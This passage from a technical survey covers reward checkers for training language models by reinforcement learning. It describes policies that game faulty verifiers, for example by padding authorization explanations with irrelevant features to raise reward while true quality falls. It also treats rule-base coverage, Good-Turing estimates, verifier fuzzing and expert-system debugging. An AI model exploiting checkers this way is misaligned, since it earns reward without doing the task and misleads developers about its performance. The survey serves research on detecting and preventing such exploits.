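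Other graph rewards measure the structure of an answer. In *UniRel*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain how two entities are connected. The simplest connection between Meghan Markle and Queen Elizabeth II might be that both are female, which tells the reader little. The reward therefore favors short connections through rare relations and entities with few links. Rarity is an imperfect measure of how informative a relation is, since a relation may be rare because it is obscure. Training raised the average reward by at least 245 percent, but a separate measure of overlap with reference answers improved by only about 27 percent.

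### Authorization rules with an exact oracle

None of these studies could compare every reward with the true quality of the reasoning. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task that makes this comparison possible. Its rules determine whether an AI agent's request to use a tool is allowed or blocked. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the data include credentials. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute the decision for every one.

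The policy's prompt contains the rules, the request and the decision already made, and the policy writes two to four sentences explaining why the rules led to that decision. The oracle checks whether the explanation cites the right features. A set of features is sufficient if its values guarantee the decision whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is a minimal reason if removing any feature would make it insufficient. With ten features there are only 1,024 possible sets, so the oracle can test them all.

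Suppose the only rule blocks interns from sending credentials. When an intern's request includes credentials, the minimal reason for blocking it is the user's role and the presence of credentials. An explanation that cites just these two features gets a true score of 1. One that adds six irrelevant features still has full recall, because it cites the whole reason, but its precision, the share of cited features that matter, is 2/8. The true score combines precision and recall as 2 × 0.25 × 1 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.4. The full formula also subtracts points for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

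### Auditing a checker before training

Arunkumar and colleagues then built seven faulty versions of this checker, modeled on shortcuts that developers take. They audited each one with artificial explanations whose true scores they knew, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones. Their main measure is selection error, which is how often the checker scores the worse of two explanations higher when their true scores differ, with a tie counted as half an error. Selection error is 0 for a checker that always ranks explanations correctly and 0.5 for one that chooses at random. They also measured whether each checker scored explanations too high or too low on average.

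The audit requires the oracle but not a policy, so a developer can run it before training. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against each checker and scored every output with the oracle. Before this training, the model's true score was 0.731 on rule sets not used in training. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

| Checker | What it gets wrong | Selection error | Average error in score | True score after training |
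|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features if the cited ones guarantee the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Counts relevant features and ignores irrelevant ones | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks only whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | Misreads whether the text cites a feature 5 percent of the time | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
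| 15% noise | The same, 15 percent of the time | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | The same, 30 percent of the time | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Confuses similar features | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Missing rule | Lacks one of the authorization rules | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Relies on a language model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

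### Padding, lost signal and noise

The policy exploited the sufficiency checker by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. In the first run, the checker's reward reached 0.940 on new rule sets while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Over training, the average number of features cited per explanation rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered, and it received a reward of 1.00 but a true score of 0.55. The explanations did not get longer, so monitoring their length would not have revealed the padding.

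Training against the recall-only checker had the same effect, with the checker's reward reaching 0.974 while the true score fell to 0.692. Path rewards that count relevant terms without penalizing irrelevant ones may be open to the same exploit, although Arunkumar and colleagues did not test a knowledge graph.

The outcome-only checker caused a different problem by giving all outputs in a group the same reward in 137 of the 150 steps, because nearly every explanation stated the right decision. The policy learned nothing from those steps, and its true score stayed close to the starting value, whereas it improved with the exact checker.

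The noisy checkers did harm even though their errors had no pattern for the policy to exploit. A checker that misreads each of ten features 15 percent of the time makes at least one error on about 80 percent of explanations. With 30 percent noise, the true score ended as low as with the sufficiency checker. In an earlier setup that did not limit the size of updates, a run with 15 percent noise collapsed to 0.083.

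The coarse categories and the language-model judge did little harm, apart from one coarse-category run that ended 0.065 below the average of the exact runs. These checkers often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and the training algorithm depends mainly on the ranking within each group. The audit found that the judge had a low selection error and gave scores that were slightly too low on average. The researchers had informally expected the policy to exploit the judge because it had seemed too generous at the start of training. The judge result comes from a single run.

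### What the audit predicted, and what did not replicate

To connect the audit to the outcome, Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula for the loss in true score compared with exact training:

loss ≈ β · s · u

Here s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which rewards within a group differed. β is 1.81 for checkers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547, so the formula predicts a loss of 0.21, close to the actual loss of 0.204. For the outcome-only checker, it predicts only about half the loss.

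The researchers chose the factors to match these 13 runs, so the good fit is not a successful forecast. They audited the checkers on one fixed rule set before training, but did the audit shown in the table only after the runs had finished.

The researchers then tested the findings with new training software, two models and several technical settings. The sufficiency checker lowered the true score compared with exact training in all ten new comparisons, and in seven of them the drop was more than twice its standard error. The drops ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, all smaller than the original average of 0.218. The researchers tested several explanations for the difference, including the number of trainable parameters and numerical precision, but none accounted for it. The starting model did matter in one case, where longer preliminary training increased the drop for the model Phi-3.5-mini from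 0.017 to 0.087.

Checkers that scored too high again did more harm for the same selection error. The estimated ratio was 3.2, compared with 2.3 originally, but its confidence interval ran from 1.0 to 10.5. The audit is therefore more useful for identifying dangerous checkers than for predicting how much damage they will do. All the trained models were small, and a larger one did not fit on the available hardware.

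The researchers also adapted 14 public rule sets from real software. Training on them revealed little, because the untrained model already scored 0.759 and many training steps provided no signal. The model that had learned to pad on the artificial rules also padded its explanations of the real ones. Its true score of 0.779 was the highest of the six models tested, though not by a significant margin. In these rule sets, citing almost every feature raised recall enough to make up for the lower precision, so even the exact formula did not reveal the padding.

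### The missing rule

Arunkumar and colleagues also measured the effect of deleting a single rule. In one fixed set of eight removable rules, deleting the most influential one reversed 10.1 percent of all decisions, or about 12,600 of the 124,416 combinations. Deleting any other rule reversed between 2.3 and 6.1 percent. An audit can't find these reversals without the full rule set, because the incomplete checker applies its remaining rules consistently. Developers rarely have a complete set to compare with, so it is hard to measure what a rule base covers.

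Even with the full rules, selection error barely reflected the problem. It was 0.042 for the checker without the most influential rule, about the same as for 5 percent noise.

The researchers trained against checkers with a missing rule, though not against this one. Removing a rule from each of the training rule sets did no measurable harm. The policy reached true scores of 0.875 and 0.840, compared with an average of 0.871 for exact training.

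This result doesn't show that a policy would ignore a missing rule in general. The prompts contained the full rules and the correct decision, and the policy only had to explain that decision, so it could not gain by making a request that the missing rule would have blocked. If an agent chose its own actions and earned a reward for every action the checker allowed, deleting a blocking rule would create false positives that the agent could exploit.

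### Clinical guidelines and legal rules

Several training runs have drawn rewards from clinical guidelines. *MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract 4,750 candidate recommendations from 841 guidelines. After filtering and checks, 2,793 became short programs that take a patient's data and return the recommended action. During reinforcement learning, the model being trained received a reward of 1 if its answer matched the program's output. Reinforcement learning and earlier fine-tuning on the same material together raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four clinical tests from 53.3 to 58.9 percent.

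The policy can't exploit the gaps left by the excluded recommendations, because those recommendations produce no training questions. A wrongly translated recommendation is more dangerous, since it produces a wrong answer key. Shen and colleagues reran the programs and got every stored answer again, but this showed only that the programs were consistent. A spot check found an error in the program for a guideline on collecting urine from children. The guideline calls for a catheter if a reliable clean sample isn't available, but the program could recommend both methods. Correcting the program changed four of the eight training cases for that rule.

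The reward also didn't depend on the reasoning. On guidelines outside the training set, the model chose the right action in 68.3 percent of cases, but language-model judges found that its stated reasons supported the right action in only about 60 percent. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) warns that checking only the final action can reward a procedure that would fail if the case changed. But rewarding the reasoning too doesn't always help. Average accuracy fell to 56.2 percent when Shen and colleagues added a language model's score for consistency with the guideline to the reward.

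Other projects include guidelines or laws in the reward, but they differ in how much they rely on rules to calculate it. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) trains a model for liver cancer with a reward that combines accuracy, interpretability, clinical evidence and consistency with guidelines. *Context Reasoner* (2025) uses a rule-based reward for compliance with European and American privacy law and the EU AI Act. In *Unilaw-R1* (2025), a language model instead scores the legal validity of an answer from 0 to 2. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) enforces privacy norms with a keyword check, which it describes as "simple and auditable but coarse". Such a check can miss private information that the agent paraphrases.

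*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes training a policy to translate laws into an extension of Catala, a programming language for legal rules. The proposal has not led to a training run. A translation would earn full reward if it satisfied the language's type rules and passed a set of tests, and partial reward if it satisfied only the type rules. The paper calls this reward "non-gameable in the relevant sense" because the policy can't earn it without passing the checks, but it concedes that a translation can encode the wrong rule. The tests would come from legal commentary and worked examples, so they could have gaps like any other test suite.

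Catala can make some gaps visible. Laws often state a general rule and then list exceptions, and Catala programs have the same structure. If neither the rule nor any exception applies, the program returns an "empty" result instead of a default verdict. A missing exception does not produce an empty result, because the general rule still gives an answer. Under German law, for example, a deadline that falls on a Sunday moves to the next working day. If a translation omits this exception, the program returns the Sunday as the deadline.

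### What a reasoner or validator would reward

None of these training runs uses an OWL reasoner or a SHACL validator as the reward, and SHACL rewards in particular seem to be rare. We therefore have to infer how a policy would respond to such a reward from how the tools work and from experiments with similar checkers.

A policy rewarded for passing a reasoner's consistency check could exploit missing facts or claim nothing, as in the penicillin example. SHACL shapes that require certain information would prevent empty outputs, but they might encourage the policy to fill the fields with anything that fits. In the AlchemBERT example, the validator could confirm that the graph now named a dataset, but a shape that only requires a dataset doesn't check whether it is the right one. The repair model had the original sources and wasn't training on the verdict. But a policy rewarded only by that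 shape would get the same reward for inventing a plausible name as for giving the correct one, and it could do so for every prompt that required a dataset.

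## Measuring what a rule base covers

Arunkumar and colleagues could measure the effect of a missing rule because they had the complete rules. Developers who lack the complete rules can compare a checker with other references, such as a list of attributes, a set of test cases, a body of text, an expert's answers or a sample of outputs. Researchers have developed such methods for expert systems, ontologies and software testing. Each method gives a definite result, but only relative to the reference the developer chose.

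### Combinations of conditions without a rule

One of the oldest methods lists every combination of conditions and looks for those that no rule covers. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that does this for ONCOCIN, a Stanford expert system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. The program groups the rules that determine the same thing, such as the dose of one drug, and collects the attributes in their conditions. It then makes a table of every combination of those attributes' values and checks which rules apply to each.

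Suppose an airline trains an agent to handle refund requests, and the checker rewards decisions that agree with four rules:

- Grant a refund if the customer booked within the last 24 hours.
- Grant a refund for any business ticket.
- Grant a refund for an economy ticket with travel insurance.
- Refuse a refund for a basic economy ticket without insurance if the customer booked more than 24 hours ago.

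The conditions mention three attributes: the fare (three values), the time of booking (two) and insurance (two). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations:

| Fare | Last 24 hours, insured | Last 24 hours, uninsured | Earlier, insured | Earlier, uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy | Grant | Grant | **No rule** | Refuse |
| Economy | Grant | Grant | Grant | **No rule** |
| Business | Grant | Grant | Grant | Grant |

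Two combinations have no rule. Once the developer adds a rule for each, the program reports no further gaps.

Suppose a customer books a flight in the morning, takes it at noon and asks for a refund in the evening. The first rule grants the refund, so the checker would reward the agent for refunding a flight the customer has already taken. The method misses this error because it looks for situations without a rule, and this situation has a rule that is too coarse. No rule mentions whether the customer has flown, so the table has no column for it. Adding the column by hand would give the table 24 combinations but still produce no warning, because a rule that ignores an attribute applies to all of its values, so all 24 would count as covered.

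Default rules can also hide gaps. Suwa and colleagues show a table for the dose of the drug Cytoxan, with eight combinations of three attributes. Two combinations had no rule, both for patients whose blood counts called for a lower dose. The program drafted the missing rules in English and left the dose blank for an expert to fill in. Two other combinations counted as covered only because a default rule applied. A reward checker always has a default verdict, so its developer would have to leave that verdict out of the table to find missing rules.

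If the program finds no gaps, there is a rule for every combination of the attributes and values that appear in the existing rules. Those values can be coarse. For example, the Cytoxan rules had a separate value only for the first cycle of chemotherapy, so the table put all later cycles under "other". The table also grows quickly, since 20 yes-or-no attributes have more than a million combinations.

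The method was still useful in practice. While the Stanford team was building ONCOCIN, the program suggested rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also flagged combinations that made no medical sense, so an expert had to review its suggestions. One of these false alarms led the team to notice that several yes-or-no attributes were really different values of a single attribute.

*Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes a program called CHECK that looks for problems in a rule base, including attribute values that no rule refers to and conclusions that the system can never reach. If the airline's developer had declared "first class" as a fourth fare but written no rule that mentions it, CHECK would report the omission. The table method would miss it because it takes its values from the rules. But CHECK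 depends on the declared list, so it would not reveal that the list lacks an attribute for whether the customer has flown.

### Rules that the tests exercise

Another approach is to run test cases through the rule base and record which rules they use. Barr (1997), in *Applications of Rule-Base Coverage Measures to Expert System Evaluation*, represents the rules as a graph that leads from findings, through intermediate conclusions, to final ones. She defines five measures of how thoroughly a set of tests has covered the graph. In roughly increasing order of difficulty, the tests must:

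1. reach every final conclusion;
2. reach every intermediate conclusion as well;
3. use every intermediate conclusion on the way to every final conclusion it can lead to;
4. do the same for every finding;
5. use every link in the graph.

Suppose a small medical system has three rules. Fever and a cough imply infection, a high white blood cell count also implies infection, and infection with a shadow on the chest X-ray implies pneumonia. A test patient with fever, a cough and a shadow satisfies the first three measures. Adding a second patient with a high white cell count and a shadow satisfies the other two, so two tests cover the whole rule base by the strictest measure.

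Neither test shows what the system does with a lung cancer patient who has a fever and a cough. The tumor casts a shadow, so the system diagnoses pneumonia by a path that the first test already covered. Barr's measures count only links that exist, so a missing rule for cancer can't lower the score. Deleting a rule that no test has used would raise the percentage of links covered, because its links would no longer count toward the total.

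Barr suggests using coverage to find rules that may be unnecessary. If the test cases represent the cases the system will meet, and the system handles them correctly, then rules that no test uses are candidates for removal. But rules for rare cases are the most likely to go unused in a limited set of tests, so a team that overestimates how representative its tests are could create new gaps by removing those rules.

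Coverage measures show which parts of the rule base the test results apply to. Barr warns that developers usually present accuracy figures as if they applied to all the rules, although performance in the untested sections is unknown. The developer of a reward checker could measure coverage by recording which rules determine the checker's verdicts on a sample of outputs. If a rule for fractions was never used, the checker's accuracy on that sample doesn't show how well it handles fractions.

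### Three ways to test an ontology

An ontology can lack terms, general statements or individual facts. The earlier allergy example lacked the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin. Three methods for testing ontologies would handle this gap differently.

Grüninger and Fox proposed competency questions in *Methodology for the Design and Evaluation of Ontologies* (1995). Before building an ontology, developers write down the questions it must be able to answer. They then express these questions formally and test whether the ontology's terms and axioms are sufficient to answer them. One question might be "Which drugs must a patient with a penicillin allergy avoid?" The example ontology gives the answer ampicillin, so it would pass a test that requires only an answer. Someone would find the gap only by comparing that answer with a correct list of drugs. Grüninger and Fox also called for proofs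 of the conditions under which the answers are complete, which is stricter. Both checks cover only the questions the developers wrote.

*Data Driven Ontology Evaluation* (Brewster et al., 2004) compares ontologies with texts about the same field. Software extracts the important terms from the texts and looks for matching concepts in the ontology. If it extracts 200 terms and finds matches for 150, the ontology covers 75 percent of the vocabulary. The unmatched terms suggest concepts to add, without anyone having to think of them first. But the method doesn't test whether the relations between terms are complete, so "amoxicillin" would count as covered just because the ontology contains the word. It also can't find a missing concept that the texts don't mention.

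The third method, attribute exploration, gives the strongest guarantee. Baader, Ganter and colleagues adapted it to ontologies in *Completing Description Logic Knowledge Bases Using Formal Concept Analysis* (2007). The developer chooses a fixed set of class names, and a program asks an expert whether things in some of these classes always belong to certain others. If the expert says yes, the program adds the statement to the ontology as an axiom. If not, the expert gives a counterexample, which the program adds as a fact. The program skips questions whose answers already follow from the ontology.

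For the names "antibiotic", "penicillin" and "aminopenicillin" (a subgroup of penicillins), the program might ask whether every aminopenicillin is a penicillin, and the expert says yes. The program might then ask whether every penicillin is an aminopenicillin, and the expert says no and gives penicillin V as a counterexample. At the end, every true statement of this form follows from the ontology, and every false one has a counterexample in it.

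This guarantee depends on the expert answering correctly, since a mistaken yes becomes an axiom. It also applies only to the chosen names, and the number of questions can grow very quickly as developers add more names. It covers general statements, not every individual fact. If the ontology recorded that amoxicillin is an aminopenicillin, the new axiom would close the gap, because the reasoner could conclude that amoxicillin is a penicillin. If the ontology listed amoxicillin only as a drug, the gap would remain even after complete exploration.

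### Estimating how many facts are missing

More recent research estimates how much a knowledge base lacks without identifying the missing items. Razniewski and colleagues survey this work in *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (2024). Numbers in text are one source of evidence. If an article says a politician has three children and the knowledge base lists two, one is missing.

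Other methods come from ecology. A biologist can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many fish in a second catch have marks. In a 2019 study of Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, Luggen and colleagues treated each mention of an item in an edit as a sighting. They used the pattern of repeated sightings to estimate how many items a class should contain.

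The same reasoning could apply to a rubric. Suppose one expert writes ten criteria for a question, another independently writes eight, and five appear on both lists. The second expert found half of the first's criteria. If the second expert also found half of all the criteria that matter, there are 8 / 0.5 = 16 in total. Together the experts wrote 13 different criteria, so about three are missing.

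This calculation assumes that the two experts choose their criteria independently. But both will tend to write the obvious criteria and omit the same unusual ones. Their lists then overlap more than independent lists would, which makes the estimate too low. If both experts wrote the same eight criteria, the estimate would be zero missing criteria, even if their training had led them to overlook the same ones.

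### The chance of an unseen kind of output

A developer can also sample outputs from the policy and estimate how often it produces something not in the sample. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats software testing as a search for new species, where each test input is a captured animal and the program behavior it causes is the animal's species. Testers can then use ecologists' existing methods for estimating how much a sample has missed.

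One of these is the Good-Turing estimate. According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes in the Second World War. The chance that the next observation is of an unseen kind is approximately

number of kinds seen exactly once / number of observations

Suppose a developer samples 10,000 outputs and groups them into kinds, for example by answer format and type of error. If 12 kinds appear exactly once, the estimate is 12 / 10,000 = 0.12 percent.

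This works because exactly 12 of the 10,000 outputs are the only ones of their kind. If the outputs are in random order, each was equally likely to come last, so the chance that the last one was of a new kind was 12 in 10,000. The next output should have about the same chance of being of a new kind.

The estimate gives an approximate upper limit on how often the policy produces false positives of unseen kinds, since these are only some of the outputs of unseen kinds. It doesn't show how many unseen kinds exist, what they are, or whether the checker would judge them correctly. False positives can also occur within the kinds already seen, and finding those requires inspecting the sample.

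Even a small estimate can mean many outputs. In a training run as long as R1-Zero's, 0.12 percent would be about 6,400 outputs of kinds the sample missed, even if the policy never changed.

The result also depends on how the developer defines a kind. If the only kinds are "short" and "long", each will appear many times and the estimate will be zero. If outputs must have identical text to count as the same kind, nearly every long output will be its own kind and the estimate will be close to 100 percent. A useful grouping would separate outputs that the checker might treat differently, but the developer may not know which features matter. The developer could group an output containing "python" with ordinary solutions if nobody suspected that the word affected the verdict.

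### Outputs with several features

The simple formula can fail when one observation belongs to many kinds at once. One run of a program executes many pieces of code, just as one output can have many features. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which, after 99 runs, four pieces of code have each been executed in only one run. The hundredth run takes a rare path about 1,000 steps long, and the number rises to 1,021. The formula now gives 1,021 / 100 = 10.21, which can't be a probability.

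The solution is to count the runs that contain at least one such piece of code, instead of counting the pieces. Only three of the 100 runs do, so the estimate is 3 percent. On eight real programs with randomly generated inputs, this method's median error was one-fifth that of the original formula.

Lee and Böhme also distinguish the chance of seeing something new from the residual risk, the chance that the next input triggers a bug nobody has found. Most new behavior is harmless, so the residual risk is usually much lower. In tests with real bugs, even the improved method overestimated the residual risk by a factor of roughly 40 to 350. This error is on the safe side, because it leads developers to test longer than necessary.

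### Why the estimate fails during training

Good-Turing assumes that future outputs come from the same distribution as the sample, but training is meant to change that distribution. Even an accurate estimate for the starting model can therefore miss a false positive that becomes common after training. Suppose all 10,000 outputs respond to one hard prompt that the model never solves. A false positive with a probability of 1 in 100,000 has a 90 percent chance of being absent from the sample. If the checker rejects everything else, then under the filter formula from earlier, with a penalty weight of β = 0.1, training makes the false positive about 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected outputs. It would then make up 18 percent of outputs.

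Software testers have a similar problem with greybox fuzzers, which run a program on large numbers of automatically generated inputs to expose errors. A greybox fuzzer keeps each input that reaches new code and generates further inputs from it, so earlier results influence where it searches next. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that this feedback makes a given error more likely to turn up as the search continues. Estimators designed for a fixed distribution therefore underestimate the risk. An engineer who relied on these estimators might have to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety they indicated.

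Correcting for this is difficult. Lee and Böhme tested three estimators designed for adaptive search on eight programs, each fuzzed for 24 hours. They compared the estimated chance of reaching new code with the measured one:

| Estimator | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Restarts the count whenever the search changes | About 2,600 times too low |
| Averages separate estimates for each retained input | About 70 times too high |
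| The same, but counts runs instead of pieces of code | About 33 times too high |

The first estimator was at least 100 times too low for every program. The other two overestimate, which is safer, but by so much that developers would struggle to decide when to stop.

None of these estimators was designed for a policy in training. A greybox fuzzer searches for anything new, whereas training reinforces whatever earns a reward, so a policy's outputs can become less varied as it increasingly exploits one false positive. The number of rare kinds of output might then fall just as the checker's errors become more harmful. A developer could repeat the Good-Turing estimate for each saved version of the policy, but each result would apply only to that version.

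*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 checkers for robots. Some come with a margin of error around each score, which developers choose so that it contains the true value for, say, 90 percent of test cases. That percentage holds only while new cases resemble the test cases, and training a policy against the score changes the cases the checker receives.

A sample from the starting model can still be informative if training leaves its errors mostly unchanged. Zhang used such a sample to audit leaky program tests, and reports a rank correlation of 0.80 between an exercise's leakiness before training and how much reward wrong programs earned on it during training. The correlation was 0.79 after adjusting for difficulty. But the wrong programs in that experiment did not become more common. An audit of this kind would be less reliable for a model that later learned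 to exploit a trigger it rarely produced at first.

### Fuzzing a checker before training

A developer can construct outputs that are likely to fool the checker instead of waiting for errors to appear in a sample. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, calls this verifier fuzzing. A program takes tasks with known answers and generates altered outputs, such as a solution that gives two contradictory answers, a function that merely prints the expected result, or a call to the wrong software tool. Each output has a label recording whether it is actually correct. The developer then runs both the checker and a stricter one on these outputs and examines those that only the original checker accepts.

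Ray first tested deliberately flawed checkers. A mathematics checker that used the first number it found accepted 83 percent of wrong outputs. Requiring a marker before the final answer reduced that rate to 23 percent. Adding a test for contradictory answers made no difference, but a stricter numerical tolerance brought the rate to zero. Such comparisons show which repairs remove false positives and which only complicate the checker.

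Ray then tried three checkers based on existing open-source software:

| Checker | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Outputs it could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify (mathematics) | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 90 of 100 |
| A checker based on SymPy (mathematics) | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 76 of 100 |
| jsonschema (requests to software tools) | 0 of 80 | None tested | 0 of 80 |

All ten of Math-Verify's errors were on outputs that contained the expected value but did not present it as a final answer in the required form. Whether these are real errors depends on whether the designer wants to require an explicit final answer, as Ray's stricter checker does.

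In the jsonschema test, the software accepted no wrong outputs, but only because it could not read any of them. This perfect result is meaningless because the test never reached the rules. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many outputs a checker could read and how many it accepted, along with its false positive rate.

To test whether a search could exploit the faults, Ray used two simple learning methods that chose among fixed output templates. With the faulty mathematics checker, one method reached an average reward of 0.97, although the stricter checker accepted only 17 percent of its outputs. When the stricter checker supplied the reward, reward and correctness necessarily matched, because the same checker also measured correctness.

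In 94 of 100 trials, a random search needed at most two attempts to find a wrong output that the faulty mathematics checker accepted. This rate reflects how many of the templates were designed to fool the checker, so it doesn't indicate how quickly a language model would find the same faults. Ray did not train a language model in any of these experiments.

### What a clean result shows

A false positive found by fuzzing shows that the checker has a gap, but the meaning of a clean result depends on where the test outputs came from. Ray's strict mathematics checker accepted none of 120 wrong outputs in each round of testing. Those outputs came from templates that a person wrote, so the result doesn't establish how often the checker would accept a policy's wrong outputs. Ray states that it means zero errors on the generated cases only. If the 120 had been a random sample of a policy's wrong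 outputs, the developer could be 95 percent confident that the checker accepts fewer than about 2.5 percent of such outputs. A developer who writes both the templates and the checker may also overlook the same problem in both.

Even a valid bound of 2.5 percent would be weak protection, because training can find and reinforce much rarer triggers. Wan and colleagues argue that an occasional error matters little when developers use a checker to choose among existing outputs, but that a checker used as a reward must have "no exploitable region" that the policy can reach. Yet every accuracy figure in their survey came from outputs that nobody had optimized against the checker.

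They recommend two further measurements for any checker used as a reward. The first is its error rate on outputs from both the start and the end of training, measured against correct labels from an independent source. The second is the number of false positives that a deliberate search finds. The search is a harder test if, like training, it can change its outputs in response to the checker's scores instead of using a fixed list of templates.

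*Assurances in Software Testing*, a 2018 research agenda, points out a corresponding limit in computer security, where an estimate of the remaining risk applies only to attackers whose resources and search methods are no better than the tester's. A policy in training can easily exceed that limit. It may produce millions of outputs and adjust to the score for each one, while the developer's search before training may have covered only a few thousand.

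## Finding and fixing faults in a rule base

Fuzzing or a sample of outputs can show that a checker gives a wrong verdict, but the developer still has to find the rule responsible and change it without making other verdicts wrong. This kind of debugging starts from a contradiction, a conclusion known to be false, or a case with the wrong result. Builders of expert systems mostly worked from failed cases, while ontology researchers developed methods for tracing contradictions and false conclusions.

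### Tracing a wrong conclusion with an expert

The program TEIRESIAS let an expert correct MYCIN's rules without a programmer. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) demonstrates it on a fault created by deleting one rule. Without that rule, MYCIN named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as likely causes of one patient's blood infection. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that *Klebsiella* and a type of *Proteus* were missing.

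TEIRESIAS had a record of every rule MYCIN had tried, so it could work backward from the wrong answer:

1. It displayed the rule that had produced *Pseudomonas*. One of the rule's conditions was that the organism's family is unknown.
2. The expert approved the rule but replied that MYCIN should have known the family, Enterobacteriaceae.
3. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have identified this family and marked the condition on which each had failed.
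4. The expert replied that both rules were correct and that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule had to be missing.
5. The expert supplied one. If the patient has this type of blood infection and the sample comes from a normally sterile site, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae.

TEIRESIAS then compared the new rule with existing rules on the same topic. Those that included the infection and the site usually also included the organism's point of entry into the body, so TEIRESIAS suggested adding this patient's point of entry, the digestive tract, as a condition. The expert agreed. When TEIRESIAS reran the case, all three errors were gone. The new rule stopped the *Pseudomonas* rule from applying, and once the family was known, another rule could identify the two missing organisms.

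Such narrow questions help experts state knowledge they may never have put into words. But the search could begin only because the expert knew the right answer. Davis saw "no easy ways to deduce the incompleteness of the knowledge base" from its contents alone. A topic without rules isn't necessarily a gap, since some facts, such as a patient's name, can't be deduced from rules. TEIRESIAS could list the topics with the weakest sets of rules, but one topic may need only three or four rules and another more than a hundred.

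The same difficulty affects reward checkers. If a checker accepts a bad output because a rule is too loose, the developer can find the fault by using a record of the rules it applied. If it accepts the output by default, no rule was responsible, and the developer has to work out which rule should have rejected it.

### How one correction affects other cases

Rerunning the failed case shows only that the correction works for that case. The condition about the digestive tract guaranteed that the new rule would apply to this patient, but Davis acknowledges that the right condition may be more general. If so, MYCIN could repeat its mistake on a patient whose infection had entered elsewhere. A correction can also be too broad and change verdicts that were right.

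*Maintenance Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems* (Bench-Capon and Coenen, 1992) presents checks for rule bases derived from regulations, with insurance and pension claims at British Coal as the test case. After adding a rule, the developer looks for duplicates, missing rules and conflicts. The developer also checks after removing a rule, because some cases may no longer be covered by any rule.

Rules can conflict without strictly contradicting each other. Suppose an airline's rule base makes all student tickets refundable, and someone adds a rule that no student ticket is refundable. Both rules can be true if there are no student tickets. Bench-Capon and Coenen call this a soft inconsistency, meaning that the rules imply something is impossible although the developer knows it happens.

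### Ripple-down rules

Repeated corrections made GARVAN-ES1 hard to maintain. This expert system had interpreted thyroid tests at the Garvan Institute in Sydney since 1984, and it grew to about 650 rules for 60 diagnoses. Compton and Jansen attributed the problem to how experts explain their decisions. They argued that experts justify why a decision is correct instead of reporting how they reached it. The justification is adequate for the case at hand, but it can fail when an engineer turns it into a general rule.

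A study of geologists also suggests that experts' rules depend on context. *Assessing Responses to Situated Cognition* (Menzies, 1996) reports that the geologists reviewed their own and each other's rule bases twelve weeks after building them. One understood only three-fifths of her own rule base, and in one pairing an expert agreed with a colleague's rule base only 8.3 percent of the time.

Compton and Jansen's solution, ripple-down rules, attaches each correction to the case that prompted it. Nobody edits the faulty rule. The expert instead adds an exception, which applies only to cases that would otherwise have received the faulty rule's conclusion. Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, give an example from a rebuilt version of the thyroid system, in which each diagnosis has a number:

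| Rule | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Default | No thyroid disorder |
| Exception to the default: two measures of thyroid hormone (T3 and FTI) are low | 32 |
| Exception to that rule: the hormone that stimulates the thyroid (TSH) is high | 11 |
| New exception to the rule for 11: the record lists the patient as sick | 15 |

Before the expert added the last rule, the system gave patient 41 diagnosis 11, but the right diagnosis was 15. The system displayed this patient's data beside those of patient 25, the only earlier patient whose diagnosis came from the same rule. The two records differed in three attributes. The expert chose one of these differences, that patient 41 was sick and patient 25 was not, as the condition for the exception.

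The new rule leaves patient 25's diagnosis unchanged and can't affect anyone whose diagnosis comes from a different rule. In an ordinary rule base, a small change can alter results elsewhere, which is partly why XCON's rules were so hard to repair. But the new exception may still be wrong for future patients. The system will now give diagnosis 15 to a sick patient with the same test results who should receive 11, and the comparison with patient 25 could not have revealed this error.

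A later version handles cases with several independent conclusions. The expert must distinguish the new case from every stored case that the new rule would also cover. Compton, Preston and colleagues, in *Knowledge based systems that have some idea of their limits*, report that experts usually wrote a precise enough rule after seeing two or three of the stored cases.

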